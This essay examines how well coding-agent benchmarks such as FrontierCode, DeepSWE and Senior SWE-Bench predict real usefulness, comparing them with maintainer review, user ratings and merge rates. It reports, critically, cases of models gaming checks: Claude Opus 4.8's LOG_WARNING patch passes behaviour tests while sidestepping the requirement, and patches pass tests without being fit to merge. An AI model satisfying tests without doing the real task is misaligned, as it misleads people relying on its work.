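Having maintainers read every patch is slow and has to be repeated for each new model. Cognition designed FrontierCode to avoid this by having maintainers write down their standards in advance. Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the coding agent Devin and develops its own models.

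*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For every task they listed "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging a patch, along with less serious points of quality. A patch with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

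Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. The agent must also write its own tests that fail on the original code, since a test that passes there doesn't detect the bug. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and how long it may be, and an AI model judges style and design. If a patch works but uses different function names from the reference patch, another AI tool can adapt the tests to it. This should prevent false rejections like the one OpenAI found in the pylint task.

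One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to handle every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so a test of behavior would pass. The maintainer treated this as a blocker because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its output, only the first line would move.

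Lu and colleagues cite METR for the claim that patches often pass older tests without being fit to merge. Their own measurement is of FrontierCode's grading errors, which they put at 81% below SWE-Bench Pro's. Their announcement is inconsistent about whether the 81% covers only wrong patches that pass or also correct patches that fail. They also conclude that FrontierCode gives "the most accurate ranking currently available", which doesn't follow, because a grader can apply its criteria without error and still produce a ranking that is wrong for a project with different criteria.

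GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE, but FrontierCode's first results reversed that order. On FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Drop in points |
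|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Fable 5.2. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth, which weakens any suspicion that the company designed the new version to favor itself. The drop may also mean that SWE-2 had been fitted to the old version's standards.

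DeepSeek's result is the most informative for anyone using a public leaderboard. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash nearly matched Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but fell far behind it on ExpertCrowd-SWE, and its score on FrontierCode 2.0 is less than half of Opus's. Developers can't easily train on the tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE or FrontierCode 2.0, and both show a large gap between the two models that DeepSWE doesn't.

FrontierCode has the usual setup problems of a benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, and each is listed at its best effort setting. Cognition doesn't release the tasks, so outsiders can't check the grading.

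Its standard also differs somewhat from the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found edge cases that the merged change had missed. The new version puts more weight on "thoroughness", which includes fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. OpenAI's auditors had called it a flaw when SWE-bench tests checked for problems missing from the description. Cognition argues that its agents can infer the extra work from the code. That may be fair, but careful maintainers could disagree.

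### Whose work do the tasks resemble?

The software engineer Dan Luu, in *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, compares GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE at the same effort setting, where GPT-5.5 leads by 67% to 54%. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 of the 113 tasks, Opus did better on 22, and they tied on 34. Luck isn't a plausible explanation, because a split this uneven would occur only about once in 10,000 tries if the models were equally good on such tasks.

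But the result only shows that GPT-5.5 is better on tasks like those in DeepSWE. Luu mostly uses coding agents for serious work in Rust, and only four of the 79 tasks on which the models differed are in Rust. One adds sorting by several keys to `fd`, a file-finding tool, and another makes a program called wasmi save its memory contents when it crashes. Only one task vaguely resembled anything Luu had worked on in the past year, so for Luu the effective sample is closer to one task than to 113.

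The mix of tasks can decide the winner even if every score is accurate. Suppose model A solves 70% of Python tasks and 50% of Rust tasks, while model B solves 60% and 65%. If a share $x$ of the benchmark is in Python and the rest is in Rust, A's lead in percentage points is

$$10x - 15(1-x) = 25x - 15.$$

A scores higher than B if more than 60% of the tasks are in Python, and B scores higher if less than 60% are. A would lead by 10 points on an all-Python benchmark such as SWE-bench, but trail by 2.5 points if half the tasks were in Python. Both rankings would be correct, but a Rust programmer who relied on the first would choose the worse model for Rust.

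Rankings also depend on the type of task. Luu's own small test on optimizing code ranked the models roughly as DeepSWE does, while another on writing a game-playing program ranked them more like Senior SWE-Bench does. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) recommends looking at which kinds of code change contribute to a score, and cites work by Shibaev and colleagues in which tuning a system on one coding benchmark did little to improve its results on others.

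Luu also argues that the rankings look implausible to people who use the models. This is weaker evidence, because each user's impressions too come from an unrepresentative set of tasks, and the user usually knows which model is which.

Senior SWE-Bench has a further difficulty because it tries to grade taste. To count as "tasteful", a patch must do well enough on a rubric and be less than twice as long as the reference solution. In one task, the reference replaces a single line, which counts as two changed lines (one removed and one added), so a tasteful patch can have at most three. Opus 4.7 wrote what appears to be the same fix but failed because it spread the fix over several lines for readability. On another task, GLM-5.2 passed with 121 lines, the most allowed.

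An AI model, apparently Claude Sonnet 4.6, applies the rubric. Luu had an agent repeat the grading ten times on the same patches from GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8, and the verdict on tastefulness differed from the official one 23% of the time. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, the number of solutions judged tasteful fell by more than half for both models. Luu doesn't report whether the models changed places, but two leading entries had scored 25.0% and 24.4% on the benchmark, a gap far too small to be reliable when grading varies this much.

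### Developers' ratings

In an experiment on the coding platform OpenHands, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, gave users different versions of an agent and asked for a rating out of five stars after each piece of work. They collected data from 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating, so the researchers trained a model to predict the missing ones and estimated average satisfaction as

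$$\hat\mu = \bar{Y} + \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{f}_{\text{rated}}\right).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average of the real ratings, the two $\bar{f}$ terms are the average predictions for unrated and rated sessions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the predictions. Subtracting the average prediction for rated sessions removes any general tendency for the predictions to be too high or too low. The method narrowed the margins of error by about 40%, but it assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. They were similar in most respects, though users who gave ratings had sent more messages.

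GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks. But when the researchers sorted users' work into seven matching groups, people preferred Sonnet 4 in four of them. GPT-5's clear benchmark lead did not carry over to users' ratings. The researchers call this an anti-correlation, which is a strong term for a four-to-three split.

The same experiment also gives benchmarks some support. Moving to a stronger model raised satisfaction by 6 to 8%, while changing the scaffold's planning or memory changed it by less than 3%. Users may well be more satisfied with models that score much higher on benchmarks, even if they don't always prefer the higher scorer of two close competitors.

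Few studies report correlations across many models. *EDIT-Bench* (2025) tests models on code edits that real developers requested. Across 17 models, its scores had a correlation of 0.32 with scores on SWE-bench's "bash only" board, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7, so this is weak evidence either way. The correlation was 0.24 with Aider Polyglot, a set of coding exercises, and 0.11 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena. EDIT-Bench involves short edits, and a model that is good at those may not be the best at finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase.

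Outside coding, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. Those two could still be the best of the six, so the result doesn't show that the index ranks them wrongly.

### Accepted changes

GitHub keeps a public record of which pull requests projects merge, so it seems to offer an easy alternative to a benchmark. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by coding agents. Projects merged 82.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex, 65.2% from Cursor, 59.0% from Claude Code, 53.8% from Devin and 43.0% from GitHub's Copilot.

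Merge rates alone don't reliably rank the agents, because they also depend on the type of work, from 84% for documentation to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements, and on how strict each project is. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used a statistical model to account for differences between projects and between periods, and put Claude ahead of Codex. Merge rates, like results on DeepSWE's tasks, can therefore put a different agent first when the mix changes.

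A better comparison would follow the same people on the same projects while only the model changed. The US government unintentionally created one in June 2026, when an export control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from all customers from 12 June, three days after its release, until 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, against 80.0% for Fable 5. The comparison group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never used Fable 5.

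If developers got more work accepted with the higher-scoring model, the first group's merge rate should have dropped relative to the second group's during the suspension and then recovered. Hua found that the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also looked at five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next. The new models had scored at least 5 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate of the developers who switched changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2).

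This is the most direct evidence available, but merge rates are a crude measure of whether a model helps. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the developer who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore usually reflects the developer's satisfaction rather than a reviewer's. Merge rates also could not rise much, because developers who switched models were already merging 94.5% of their pull requests before the upgrade.

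Hua also checked measures with more room to change. The share of pull requests merged within an hour, around 75%, did not change detectably either. After the upgrades, the number of merged pull requests per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who did not switch, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The paper's title claims too much, because these data can't rule out a 10% increase in finished work, which would be worth a lot to most companies. Having access to Fable 5 was also not the same as using it. After the suspension, only 27% of the first group's pull requests named the model.

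Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a higher score on hard tasks makes little difference until developers delegate harder work. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the benchmark's ranking is correct but matters little to most current users. Pull requests did not become longer or more ambitious after the upgrades, a small detail that also fits this explanation.

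Hua cites two studies in which better models did help. In an experiment by Merali, each year of progress in models cut the time people needed for assigned office tasks by about 8%. Yeverechyahu and colleagues found that contributions to open-source Python packages rose after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022. Both studies support the idea that newer models make people more productive, but this doesn't establish that a coding leaderboard ranks models in the right order.

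These studies are too few and too different to give a single correlation between rank and usefulness. None compares a full leaderboard with hours saved or money earned.

### Why public tests are still useful

Outside measures are noisy as well. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human fixes their own projects had once merged. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer did all the reviewing. That variation may come from both the code and the reviewer. A test suite at least applies the same rule to every patch, and anyone with the tasks can check it.

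Evaluations can be expensive to build and slow to appear. At 40 hours each, FrontierCode's original 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours to write, which would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour before anyone ran a model. METR's study covered five models and appeared in March 2026, when the newest of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about six months old. Hua collected data in November about a model released in June, and Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in between. Someone choosing a model in its first week has little evidence beyond benchmark scores and a few trials of their own.

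Public test scores are often good enough to rank systems when the differences are large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed half as many of METR's tasks as the three leading models, and the maintainers also ranked it last. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead on DeepSWE and both versions of FrontierCode, even though the tasks and grading differ. Public tests are less reliable for ranking the models just below the leaders, as DeepSeek's results show, and they don't measure some faults, such as GPT-5's poor code quality.
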